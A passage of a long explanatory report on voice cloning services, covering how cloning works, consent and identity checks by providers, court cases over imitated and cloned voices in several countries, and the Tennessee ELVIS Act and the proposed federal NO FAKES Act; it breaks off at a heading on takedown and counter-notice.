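# Voice cloning services: provider liability and duties to screen customers

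## How voice cloning services work and who could be held responsible

Voice cloning generates new speech that sounds like a particular real person. Companies sell it as an online service in which the customer uploads a recording of a voice, types some text, and gets back audio of that voice reading it. Publishers use these services for narration, and people who have lost their speech use them to talk in something like their old voice. Fraudsters use them too. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) collects press reports of callers who copied relatives' voices to demand ransoms, and of a robocall that used a replica of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in a primary.

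In voice cloning, the speaker is the person whose voice is cloned, the customer is the account holder who makes or uses the clone, and the provider is the company that offers cloning as a service. What each of them does affects whether the provider should have to check the speaker's consent and the customer's identity, and who should pay when a clone causes a loss. The speaker and the customer can be the same person, as when an author clones her own voice to narrate her book, but most of the difficulty arises when they are different people.

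### From a recording to a voice

Text-to-speech software turns text into audio. A cloning system also takes a reference, which is a recording of the target voice. According to *CtrlSpeech* (2026), the text determines the words, and the reference supplies the timbre (the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch), rhythm, emotion and style.

One common method uses a neural network called a speaker encoder to convert a recording of a voice into a fixed-length list of numbers, the speaker embedding. The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) describes a system whose embedding has 192 numbers. Developers train such encoders so that two recordings of one person yield similar embeddings and recordings of different people yield dissimilar ones. A separate network, the speech generator, turns text into audio and uses the embedding to steer the audio toward that voice. An earlier system,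 SV2TTS, took its embeddings from speaker verification, the software that scores whether two recordings come from the same person. It needed only a few seconds of audio, according to Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*. Speaker verification might also catch unauthorized clones.

Other systems give the generator a compressed version of the recording itself instead of a summary. Some of these also use a transcript of the recording, and the generator continues as though the same person had kept talking. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) uses a speaker encoder by default but can continue the recording instead when a transcript is available. Using the recording itself also gives the generator information about the room's acoustics, which may be why xAI's *Custom Voices* instructions warn that background noise will end up in the clone.

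Neither method requires the speaker's help, because any reasonably clean recording will do. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* explainer describes software that can isolate one voice from a recorded meeting or interview before it is cloned. The clone itself can be very small. With Google Cloud's *Chirp 3*, it is a string of text that the customer stores and sends back when requesting speech.

### Instant clones and trained clones

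The process described so far is instant cloning. The reference guides the output but doesn't change the generator's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. ElevenLabs also sells what it calls professional cloning, which changes the parameters by fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on the speaker's recordings.

An instant clone needs little audio. Google Cloud takes up to 10 seconds. OpenAI recommends 10 to 60 seconds for its live voice model. xAI accepts up to 120 seconds and recommends at least 90. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* documentation requires at least 10 seconds and recommends one to two minutes. For a professional clone, ElevenLabs asks for 30 minutes to three hours of speech, and training usually takes three to six hours. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026), a report on a commercial Turkish service, describes building professional clones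 from one to five minutes of speech by training a small add-on to the model, which takes about two minutes of computing.

They also measured how extra audio affects a clone. On a similarity score where higher means closer to the real speaker, their instant clones rose from 0.56 with 5 seconds of reference audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a minute or more, the speech became badly garbled. Professional clones of four speakers averaged 0.77, against 0.65 for instant clones of the same people. Tests of four speakers on one company's software are thin evidence, but they fit ElevenLabs' advice that anything past two or three minutes adds little to an instant clone. Most of the likeness seems to come from the first few seconds, and an impostor on a bad phone line has little reason to seek a closer match.

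### Where a clone travels

Suppose a customer clones a man's voice from a wedding video and uses it to phone his mother and ask for bail money. Several parties each handle part of this scam without seeing all of it.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, who trained the generator | Every use, if it also runs the service; nothing, once others can download the model | Can decline to release the model |
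| Provider | The account, the uploaded recording, the typed text, the finished audio | Can refuse the recording or the text, or close the account |
| Reseller, who builds a product on the provider's service | Its own customers and what they upload | Can do the same to its own customers |
| Customer | The purpose | Everything |
| Social media platform, if the customer posts the clip | The clip and the account that posted it | Can remove the clip or suspend the account |
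| Telephone carrier | The two numbers and the length of the call, not normally the words | Can block the call or cut off the number |
| Listener | The voice, the story, whether it makes sense | Can hang up and call the son back |
| Bank | The payer, the recipient, the amount | Can query, delay or refuse the payment |

The provider can see more than anyone except the customer about how a cloned voice is used. ElevenLabs does not let customers export their clones, so outside software must call the company's servers each time it generates speech, and the company says it can trace all audio from its models to the user who generated it. According to its *Safety* page, ElevenLabs vets customers at sign-up, blocks the cloning of celebrities and other high-risk voices, monitors for abuse with automated classifiers and human reviewers, bans serious violators and refers crimes to the police. It acknowledges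 that these safeguards sometimes block honest customers and miss dishonest ones.

Providers cannot always tell from the text whether the speech they generate will be used for fraud. "I've been in an accident, please send money" could be a line from a radio play, and the provider does not hear the phone call. Providers also differ in how much data they keep. OpenAI offers some organizations an arrangement under which it retains no data from the speech they generate with its live voice model, but the arrangement does not cover creating the voice.

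When a voice cloning service is sold through a reseller, the reseller may have information about customers that the cloning company lacks. BeyondWords, for example, sells audio tools to publishers and uses ElevenLabs for all of its clones. BeyondWords' *Voice cloning* guide requires the customer to type in the speaker's name and the speaker to record a statement of agreement for each professional clone. The BeyondWords team then generates and reviews the clone. Unless BeyondWords passes those details on, ElevenLabs deals with one business account and knows little about the publishers and journalists behind it.

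Once a clip leaves the provider, those who handle it next have few ways to tell that it is synthetic. ElevenLabs publishes a classifier that estimates whether its own tools made a given clip, which helps a platform that has the file and checks it. Saygili and colleagues label every response as AI-generated, but the label is in data that accompanies the audio. They do not yet watermark the sound itself, so a phone call would not carry the label. Sharma and colleagues cite several studies in which unaided listeners struggled to tell synthetic speech from real speech. The bank that handles a resulting payment may also see nothing unusual. In one case in the Copyright Office's collection, fraudsters stole $25.6 million by replicating the faces and voices of a finance firm's chief and staff. An employee made the payment, so it could have looked to a bank like an ordinary, authorized instruction.

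### Consent and identity are separate checks

People use "verification" to mean either checking whether the person whose voice is cloned agreed to the cloning (consent verification) or checking whether the customer is who they say they are (identity verification).

Checking a customer's identity and checking a speaker's consent give a voice cloning provider different information. If a customer signs up with his passport and a company credit card, then uploads a stranger's podcast, the provider knows who he is but not whether the stranger agreed to be cloned. A woman who opens an account under a false name and reads a consent sentence into her microphone has clearly agreed to have her voice cloned, but the provider doesn't know who she is. If she then uses the clone to make a thousand fraudulent robocalls, police who trace them to her account will find a false name.

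The first check protects the speaker before the clone exists. The second may deter some misuse, but it mostly helps victims and police afterwards. Many services have run neither and relied on self-attestation, where the customer ticks a box claiming to have permission. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that four of the six services in a Consumer Reports test asked for no more than that.

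Providers that go further mostly check consent. OpenAI and Google Cloud have the speaker read a fixed sentence beginning "I am the owner of this voice and I consent". Microsoft has speakers state their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, which links speaker and customer in one recording, though a spoken name proves little by itself. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a new sentence for every session so that nobody can reuse an old recording. None of these checks establishes who holds the account. OpenAI comes closest to checking both consent and the customer, because it limits cloning from recordings to "eligible customers", who must go through its sales team, and also requires the consent recording. xAI's instructions include no consent step between upload and use.

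Oddly, the checks also tend to be strictest for professional clones, which already require the most audio, and weakest for instant ones, even though a ten-second clone would suit the bail-money call. Saygili and colleagues require a live reading for professional clones because these reproduce a voice closely, but take the customer's word for instant ones, a gap they acknowledge. BeyondWords collects the speaker's statement for professional clones and shows only a general warning about permission for instant ones. ElevenLabs' safety page lists technological verification only for professional clones, although the company claims in its explainer to check both kinds.

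### Lawful uses that a duty would burden

Some honest customers would fail a check that compares a live reading with old recordings. Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress with progressive supranuclear palsy, shared a video in July 2024 that introduced an AI model of her voice as it was before the disease affected it. The singer Randy Travis, who had limited speech after a stroke, used AI to release his first song in over a decade. Such a check would be hard for either of them to pass. Performers who have died cannot give a live reading, but the Copyright Office counts new "performances" by them among the beneficial uses.

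In publishing and dubbing, the speaker and the customer are usually different people. BeyondWords clones the voices of journalists and podcast hosts for the organizations they work with. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* lists audio editing and narration among the tasks that cloning makes easier. Google Cloud can make a clone from an English recording speak German, Spanish, French or Portuguese, which allows an actor to be dubbed in her own voice. ElevenLabs bars its customers from making a professional clone of anyone else, even with that person's consent. Each speaker has to make the clone on her own account and then share it, which is more work for a studio with many actors than for a single narrator.

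Other uses are lawful without consent. California's statute on the commercial use of identity exempts news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns, and Ohio's exempts fictional and historical works. Providers cannot use a consent check to distinguish a satirist from a fraudster. Lawmakers could write exceptions for all these uses, but impostors would claim them.

### The legal vocabulary

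The right of publicity is a person's right to stop others from using their identity without permission. It can protect a person's voice, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023), the research arm of the U.S. Congress. In the United States, the right comes from state law and varies by state. The Congressional Research Service counts twenty-five states with statutes. Some states' laws may apply only to advertising, so they might not cover the bail-money call, though the caller has still committed fraud and may be hard to find. Newer statutes and bills often use the term "digital replica" instead, which the Copyright Office defines as a digitally created or altered recording or image that realistically but falsely depicts a person.

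Secondary liability means holding one party responsible for a wrong that another commits. It could apply to voice cloning providers because their customers choose the voice and the words. A claimant can also argue that the provider is itself the wrongdoer, since its computers produce the imitation. In right-of-publicity cases, the Copyright Office reports, courts have asked whether the defendant knew of the illegal act and gave substantial assistance, and several have cleared intermediaries that acted as "mere conduits". Copyright law now requires more. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court held that selling a service to the public while knowing that some buyers will infringe is not enough, and that the seller must have induced the infringement or tailored the service to it, as Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for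 Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. Because *Cox* is a copyright case, it does not settle what a provider owes someone whose voice a customer has copied.

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The model U.S. lawmakers know best is in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects online services from secondary liability for certain infringements by their users if, among other things, they run a system for taking down material on notice and cut off repeat offenders. A company that does not meet the conditions loses this protection, but that alone does not make it liable.

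"Know your customer" (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers, assess the risk they pose and keep records. Banks follow them under anti-money-laundering law. A voice cloning provider subject to similar rules would have to check a customer's identity, judge what the customer was likely to do, and be able to show later what it had known. KYC rules alone would not require anyone to ask the speaker for permission to clone their voice.

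## Court rulings on imitated and cloned voices

The leading American cases on copied voices predate cloning software. They arose in the 1980s, when advertising agencies hired singers to imitate stars who had declined the job, and courts held the companies that ordered the imitations liable. Cloning services add another party, the provider whose software makes the copy for the customer. Most cloning lawsuits so far concern voices that the provider allegedly copied for its own products, and few involve clones that customers made.

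### Hired sound-alikes

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a commercial for Ford. Her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The agency had a license from the song's owner and used neither Midler's name nor her picture. Midler sued Ford and the agency.

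In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a seller commits a civil wrong under California law when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Copyright did not help Bette Midler, because nobody can copyright a voice. California's statute on the commercial use of identity did not help her either, because the voice in the commercial belonged to Ula Hedwig, the singer hired to imitate her. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 against Ford's advertising agency.

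In 1988, Frito-Lay's advertising agency, Tracy-Locke, similarly imitated Tom Waits, who refused on principle to make commercials. The agency modeled a Doritos radio spot on his song "Step Right Up" and hired Stephen Carter, a musician who had spent years perfecting his Waits imitation. A lawyer warned the agency that, after *Midler*, the spot risked a lawsuit, and the agency recorded a second version without the imitation. Frito-Lay chose the imitation, and the agency agreed to cover the company's legal losses. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same appeals court upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages, which punish deliberate wrongdoing.

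The advertisers were defendants because they used the copied voice to sell something, which the *Midler* rule forbids. They and their agencies had also chosen which star to imitate. Neither Midler nor Waits sued the singer who did the imitating. A cloning service's customer is in roughly the same position as Ford. The provider is closer to Hedwig and Carter, the singers who supplied the imitations, but unlike them it may not know whose voice is being copied or why.

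The rule is also narrow. It would not protect a man whose voice a scammer copies from a wedding video, because he is not a professional singer and strangers would not recognize his voice.

### How Lovo got two actors' voices

Lovo, a company in Berkeley, California, sold subscriptions to text-to-speech software. Two New York voice-over actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued it in May 2024 for selling clones of their voices. On July 10, 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case. His *Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the actors' allegations, which a judge must assume are true at that stage. The ruling therefore decides which legal claims the allegations could support, but the allegations have not been proved.

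Lovo's staff approached both actors on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, under screen names that did not mention the company. In May 2020 a staff member hired Lehrman to record scripts, telling him they were for internal academic research. Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the buyer would use the recordings for nothing else, and he earned $1,200. Sage had earned $400 for a similar job in 2019. Her buyer, whom the actors identify as a Lovo co-founder, told her that the recordings were test scripts for radio ads and would stay inside the company.

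In July 2023 the actors heard a podcast narrated by what sounded like Lehrman's voice. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had cooperated on the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling Lehrman's voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". The actors allege that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice, and that Lovo played Sage's real recording next to her clone in a pitch to investors. When their lawyers complained, Lovo answered that it had full permission, that sales of the two voices were negligible and that it had removed both voices anyway. The actors say that both stayed available.

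### Why most of the trademark and copyright claims failed

The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, lets people sue over uses of their identity that confuse the public about what they endorse. Lovo argued that a voice can never qualify for this protection, and that these actors were not celebrities. Oetken rejected both arguments but dismissed the claim because a trademark identifies where a product comes from, and the actors' voices were the product. He compared the voices to photographs of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar, which an earlier court had found to identify the calendar's contents rather than its maker.

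Oetken also worried about a new voice actor who happens to sound like Lehrman. Trademark infringement requires no intent, so the actors' theory would have let Lehrman sue that person too. *Midler* avoids this problem by requiring deliberate imitation.

The actors' false advertising claim failed because Lovo had openly sold the voices as clones. Lovo also told subscribers that they were getting full commercial rights, but Oetken held that the Lanham Act covers false statements about a product's qualities or geographic origin, not false claims to have a license.

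Copyright in a sound recording protects the actual recorded sounds, and the Copyright Act expressly allows others to record new sounds that imitate them. A clone that speaks new words therefore does not infringe, however closely it resembles the original voice. The actors also argued that Lovo was responsible for what its subscribers generated, but that claim failed too, because a company cannot contribute to an infringement that nobody committed. For the same reason, *Cox v. Sony*, the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on secondary copyright liability, will seldom matter to a provider whose customers copy only a voice.

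Oetken allowed Sage's copyright claim over the investor pitch to proceed because Lovo had played her original recording there. He dismissed the claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training its model on the actors' recordings, because the complaint did not explain what training is. He let the actors amend the claim.

### Why the state-law claims survived

Sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law let a living person sue anyone who uses their name, picture or voice in New York for advertising or trade without written consent. Oetken rejected Lovo's three main defenses at this stage.

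Lovo argued that the law did not cover replicas of living people, because New York's legislature had passed a provision on digital replicas of the dead. Oetken answered that the legislature had no need to mention the living, because New York's highest court had ruled in 2018 that a computer-generated image can count as a person's portrait. He saw no reason to treat a voice differently.

The statute also gives people only one year to sue, and Lovo had published the clones well over a year before the actors sued. But each new publication starts a new one-year period, and Oetken thought this exception plausibly applied because Lovo's software kept producing new clips in the actors' voices. Under that reading, a provider can be sued for as long as it keeps a clone in service.

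Lovo's last defense was that it had sold the voices under invented names. Oetken held that this made no difference if listeners could recognize the speaker.

The consumer protection claim succeeded even though the Lanham Act claim had failed. New York's General Business Law forbids deceptive business practices generally, so it can cover a false promise of commercial rights. Subscribers paid for voices they were told they could use freely, but state law did not allow that. Although the actors were not subscribers, New York lets competitors sue when such a deception diverts their customers.

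The contract claim survived because the Fiverr messages described the recordings, the price and the limits on use, which is enough for a written contract in New York even when one side signs with a screen name. Fiverr's standard terms for voice work also excluded use in commercials unless the buyer paid extra, and Lovo conceded that it had not paid extra. Oetken dismissed the remaining claims (fraud, conversion, unjust enrichment and unfair competition), mostly because they duplicated the contract claim or because the Civil Rights Law displaces them.

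Oetken wrote that Lovo's subscribers could be liable under sections 50 and 51, just as Lovo could. Nobody had sued a subscriber, and he made the point only to explain why the subscribers had received less than they paid for. In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* ("ROP" stands for right of publicity), Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor, argues that customers would be liable only for their own uses in advertising or trade. On her reading, the New York cases do not treat the underlying product as "trade", so Lovo would be liable for playing the clones in its tutorials and promotions but not for selling them.

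If she is right, sections 50 and 51 would do little against a provider whose customers supply their own recordings, because that provider may never use the clone in advertising. Only the customer would risk liability, and even the customer might not if they used the clone for a fraudulent phone call, since that is hardly advertising or trade.

### Lovo's bankruptcy

The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, and Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss the rewritten training claim, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks lawsuits against AI companies. After two extensions, the deadline for gathering evidence was May 5, 2026. Lovo filed for liquidation under Chapter 7 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code on May 27, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Oetken paused the case until further order. A hearing on the training claim had been scheduled for June 16.

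Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo listed assets of $245,224 and liabilities of $17,788. The liabilities figure is too small to include much of what Lovo might owe the actors who sued, or the wider group of voice actors they proposed to represent. Even if they win, they can collect only from what the company has left. This limit generally weakens liability as a deterrent to small firms.

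The stay covers claims against Lovo and its property. It would not by itself stop the actors from suing subscribers, though New York's one-year filing limit might.

### Vacker v. ElevenLabs and Greene v. Google

In a similar suit in Delaware, two audiobook narrators, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, alleged that ElevenLabs had cloned their voices without consent and was letting customers use the clones, "Bella" and "Adam", for free (Pappas, *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices*, 2024). Their claims included misappropriation, violation of the right of publicity and breaking the digital locks on copyrighted recordings. The two sides settled after mediation in August 2025. This was the first settlement among 48 copyright suits against AI companies, according to *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

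A judge of the US District Court for the District of Delaware signed the *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) on November 6, 2025. The plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims against ElevenLabs again, and each side paid its own costs. The terms are confidential, so the case does not show whether ElevenLabs was liable.

David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, is suing Google over a voice in NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. Google denies copying him and says the voice came from a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. Greene's complaint cites a forensic analysis that found, with 53 to 60 percent confidence, that the voice was trained on his recordings, which is weak support for a claim of copying.

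Google moved Greene's case to federal court, and Judge Charles Breyer sent it back in July 2026. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Google suffers another legal setback* (2026), he found that federal copyright law does not displace Greene's claims because they concern a voice that sounds like his, not the use of his recordings in training. In October a California judge also refused to dismiss the case (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*).

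The *Greene v Google LLC et al REMAND order* (2026) lists a claim under the same California statute that did not help Midler and another under the state's judge-made right of publicity, the kind of claim she won. If Google did hire an actor, the statutory claim has the same problem as Midler's, because the voice would be the actor's own. The judge-made claim could still succeed if Google deliberately had the actor imitate Greene. Greene has pleaded for both possibilities by alleging that Google deliberately made the voice sound like him, whatever the technical means.

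A group of musicians including Jason Isbell has made a comparable claim against Suno, which sells an AI music generator. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes the case as a proposed class action that accuses the company of exploiting musicians' identifying attributes.

### The Illinois voiceprint suits

In May 2026, seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs, Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Samsung, Adobe and Nvidia in nine proposed class actions under Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act. *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026) reports that the act has produced thousands of suits, mostly over employees' fingerprints.

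The act requires a company to give written notice and get a signed release before it collects a person's voiceprint. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) against ElevenLabs alleges that the company took recordings from public platforms, extracted a voiceprint from each and built the results into its models. On this theory, the speaker does not have to be famous, and does not have to show that anyone recognized the voice in a clip or that it sold anything. The plaintiffs point out that ElevenLabs asks permission from celebrities such as Michael Caine, whose voices it licenses through its "Iconic Marketplace".

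Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act sets damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are greater. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation, which could multiply a single employee's claim by hundreds. The legislature amended the act in 2024 so that repeated collection of the same data from the same person in the same way allows only one recovery.

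The plaintiffs argue that the amended act still allows a separate recovery under each of five subsections, which cover matters such as collecting, keeping, sharing and profiting from the data. They cite *Clay v. Union Pacific*, an April 2026 federal appeals ruling, in support. On that reading, each person could recover between $5,000 and $25,000. The seven plaintiffs together could get at most $175,000 in these fixed damages, so the threat to ElevenLabs comes from the size of the class and from the plaintiffs' request that the court order the company to destroy or retrain its models.

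Meisel reports that the cases may depend on whether the alleged voiceprints can identify anyone. They plausibly can, since some cloning systems use speaker embeddings, which developers train to tell speakers apart. A ruling by Judge Susan Illston in *Delgado v. Meta* also helps the plaintiffs. Meta argued that the act does not cover ordinary voice recordings and that it had never used the recordings to identify the plaintiff. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains that Illston refused to end the case on those grounds.

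MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported in early August that Google and Meta had asked courts to dismiss the voice actors' suits. Judge April Perry has the Google case, according to Law360's *Marin et al v. Alphabet, Inc. et al* (2026) docket, and Judge Steven Seeger has the Meta case, according to its *Marin et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) docket. The two judges could rule differently.

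The suits are about training, but their theory could also apply to customer uploads. If the numbers that a cloning system computes from a recording are a voiceprint, a provider collects one every time a customer uploads someone else's speech. Illinois law would then already require the provider to get that speaker's written release, and a box ticked by the customer would not be enough.

### Tokyo, Beijing and Bombay

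On September 30, 2026, the Tokyo District Court ruled that the voice of Kenjiro Tsuda, an anime actor with a well-known baritone, is legally protected. An anonymous TikTok account with over 200,000 subscribers had used a voice like his to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal. The defense argued that the voice was AI-generated and merely resembled Tsuda's. Judge Aya Takahashi compared a voice to a portrait and held that using a person's voice without permission, with the obvious aim of exploiting its commercial appeal, infringes publicity rights. Associated Press' *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026) describes the ruling as the first in Japan to recognize a right to one's voice. Tsuda did not get the deletion order he wanted because the account had already closed.

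In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in a case about the cloned voice of a voice actor surnamed Yin. A media company had hired her to make recordings and passed them to a software company, which built a synthetic voice from one of them. That voice reached an app through intermediaries. The court held that a person's legal right in her voice extends to an AI version that listeners can recognize as hers, and that owning the recordings did not entitle the media company to let others clone her voice.

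The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay Yin 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). The app's operator had to apologize but owed no damages, because the court found that it was not at fault for using a voice it had bought. That finding may somewhat reassure resellers in China.

The Bombay High Court has gone furthest toward holding a toolmaker responsible. In July 2024 it granted the singer Arijit Singh an order against a group of companies and websites, some of which offered software that converts any recording into his voice. In September 2025 it granted the singer Asha Bhosle a similar order in a case whose defendants included Mayk, an American AI company. In both cases the judge reasoned that offering a tool that turns any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's personality rights, the Indian counterpart of the right of publicity. Both orders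 are temporary and were granted before any trial.

### Who made the clone

| Case | Who made the imitation | Who faced the claim | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midler (1988) | Singer hired by an agency | Advertiser and agency | Final: agency paid |
| Waits (1992) | Singer hired by an agency | Advertiser and agency | Final: damages upheld |
| Lehrman | Provider, allegedly | Provider | Ruling on the complaint, then stayed |
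| Vacker | Provider, allegedly | Provider | Settled, no ruling on liability |
| Greene | Google, allegedly; it denies this | Google | Ruling on the complaint; case continues |
| Isbell | Suno, allegedly | Suno | Complaint only |
| Illinois suits | Nine companies, allegedly, by training on the voices | The same companies | Google and Meta sought dismissal |
| Yin (Beijing) | Software company | Five companies in the supply chain | Judgment: two paid damages |
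| Tsuda (Tokyo) | Anonymous account holder, using AI | TikTok, over the account | Judgment: right recognized, no deletion |
| Singh and Bhosle (Bombay) | The tools' users | Toolmakers and others | Temporary orders |

None of these courts has given a final judgment on whether a provider is liable for a clone that its customer made, so the question remains open. The Bombay orders come closest to an answer, but they protect celebrities, and they are weak precedent even in India because the judges had not yet tested the evidence.

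The gap probably has more to do with who sues than with any legal obstacle. Voice actors can find their clones in a provider's catalogue, hire lawyers and name a company that plainly chose their voices. Someone whose voice a stranger cloned for a phone call may never learn which service the stranger used. American plaintiffs would also have to overcome Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what users post. Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the proposed federal NO FAKES Act address toolmakers directly, but none of the rulings above applied them.

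The claims in these cases also all belong to the people whose voices were used. In the bail-money call, the son might have a claim against the provider under the Illinois theory, if he lives in Illinois and the judges accept the theory. His mother, who lost the money, could not use any of the rights in the table, because the voice was not hers. She would have to argue that the provider's carelessness helped a stranger defraud her, and no plaintiff in these cases has made that argument.

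## What new statutes and bills require of cloning tools

Courts have ruled on copied voices under laws made for photographs, hired singers and fingerprints. In 2024 Tennessee passed a law that deals directly with cloning software, and members of Congress have been trying since 2023 to pass a national one. Both the Tennessee law and the federal bill cover some companies that supply the tools, as well as people who publish clones. Both prohibit those companies from offering certain kinds of product, but neither requires them to ask the speaker for permission or find out who their customers are.

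### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, took effect on July 1, 2024. According to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), its definition of "voice" covers any sound readily attributable to a particular person, including a simulation. This definition removes the obstacle that defeated Bette Midler's claim under California's statute.

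The Tennessee General Assembly's *ELVIS Act* lets people sue anyone who makes their voice available to the public knowing that they did not authorize it. Under *HB2091*, the bill that became the act, a company can also be liable for making available software, a service or a device whose "primary purpose or function" is producing "a particular, identifiable individual's" photograph, voice or likeness. The law blog Byte Back explains that this clause applies where that individual has not consented.

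A website that offers only one country star's voice, without his permission, easily fits this description. A service that will clone anyone's voice is a harder case. The provider would argue that its product makes speech in any voice, so its purpose is not to reproduce any particular individual's. A plaintiff would answer that the only function of cloning is to reproduce some particular individual's voice, and that it makes no difference that the customer chooses whose.

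If courts accepted the plaintiff's reading, providers in Tennessee would have a strong reason to check consent, because only consent would make their service lawful. But the provider's reading seems to fit the words better, since "particular, identifiable" would add little if every cloning service qualified. A company that also sells dubbing and stock voices could argue that cloning isn't its primary function, though a company that sells only instant clones could not.

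The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) lists exceptions to the act for news, public affairs and sports broadcasts, and for comment and criticism.

### What NO FAKES would prohibit

The federal bill is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, or NO FAKES Act. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts the 2026 bill as the fourth version in about three years, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025. Sponsors introduced the 2026 bill on May 20 as S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House. The Senate Judiciary Committee then replaced the whole text with its own version, which is the one the full Senate would take up. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) prints the committee's version after the original.

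The bill would give everyone, famous or not, a right to authorize digital replicas of their voice and likeness. A replica must be newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person. The right would pass to heirs for ten years after death, and they could renew it for up to seventy years if they kept using the voice or likeness in public.

Two kinds of conduct would violate this right. One is making an unauthorized replica available to the public. The other is offering the public a product or service that meets any of these tests:

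- It is primarily designed to produce digital replicas of a "specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorization.
- It has little commercially significant use apart from producing such replicas.
- The company markets it for producing such replicas, or someone working with the company does so with its knowledge.

Congress used the same three-part pattern in 1998 for tools that break the digital locks on copyrighted works. Each test for cloning tools includes the phrase "specifically identified," which largely determines which tools are covered. A site selling an unlicensed imitation of a named rapper would probably fail all three tests. A service that clones whatever recording the customer uploads is not designed to imitate anyone in particular, and it has many other uses, such as narration and dubbing.

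A general provider is most likely to face liability under the bill for its marketing. An advertisement promising that customers can sound like a named singer could make the company liable, even if a partner wrote it, provided the company knew about it. The bill would therefore give such a provider more reason to review its advertisements than its sign-up page.

It is less clear whether the tool tests would apply to Lovo, the company that allegedly sold two actors' voices under invented names. Subscribers who bought "Kyle Snow" were not told whose voice it was, so a court would have to decide whether the actor was "specifically identified". The ban on publishing replicas would more likely apply, at least to any clips Lovo posted itself.

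### Knowledge and the shield for general tools

Under NO FAKES, a company that makes an unlawful product or publishes an unlawful replica would be liable only if it knew that the product or replica was unlawful or willfully avoided knowing. A platform that hosts users' uploads would be liable only after receiving a proper notice or a court order, or after deliberately avoiding one.

The bill would apparently let a cloning provider choose which liability standard applies to it. If the provider registers an agent with the Copyright Office to receive notices, it counts as an "online service" and is liable for material that customers place there only after it receives notice. If it doesn't register, it is liable only if it has actual knowledge or willfully avoids it, and it can escape liability by removing the material as soon as feasible once it knows. But a registered provider that wants the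 takedown safe harbor must adopt a policy of closing repeat violators' accounts, and it risks higher damages if it makes no good-faith effort to comply.

Neither route rewards a provider for checking consent. If a service compares the customer's live reading with the uploaded recording and finds that the voices differ, a plaintiff could use that finding as proof of knowledge, whereas a rival that relies on a ticked box would have no such finding. Under the bill, voluntarily using tools to remove content would not by itself prove knowledge, but the text does not mention checks made before a clone exists.

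The doctrine of willful avoidance puts some limit on a provider's ability to claim it didn't know about misuse. Courts usually apply it to defendants who strongly suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it. A provider that ignored repeated warnings about one customer might meet that standard, but one that skipped a check no law required probably would not.

For general providers, however, the most important provision is a safe harbor. Supplying the product used to make a replica that someone else publishes would not by itself make a company directly or secondarily liable, unless the product meets one of the three tests. Unlike most safe harbors, this one has no conditions beyond the type of product, so a provider would not have to verify consent, identify customers, mark its audio or keep records to qualify.

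### Takedown and counter-notice

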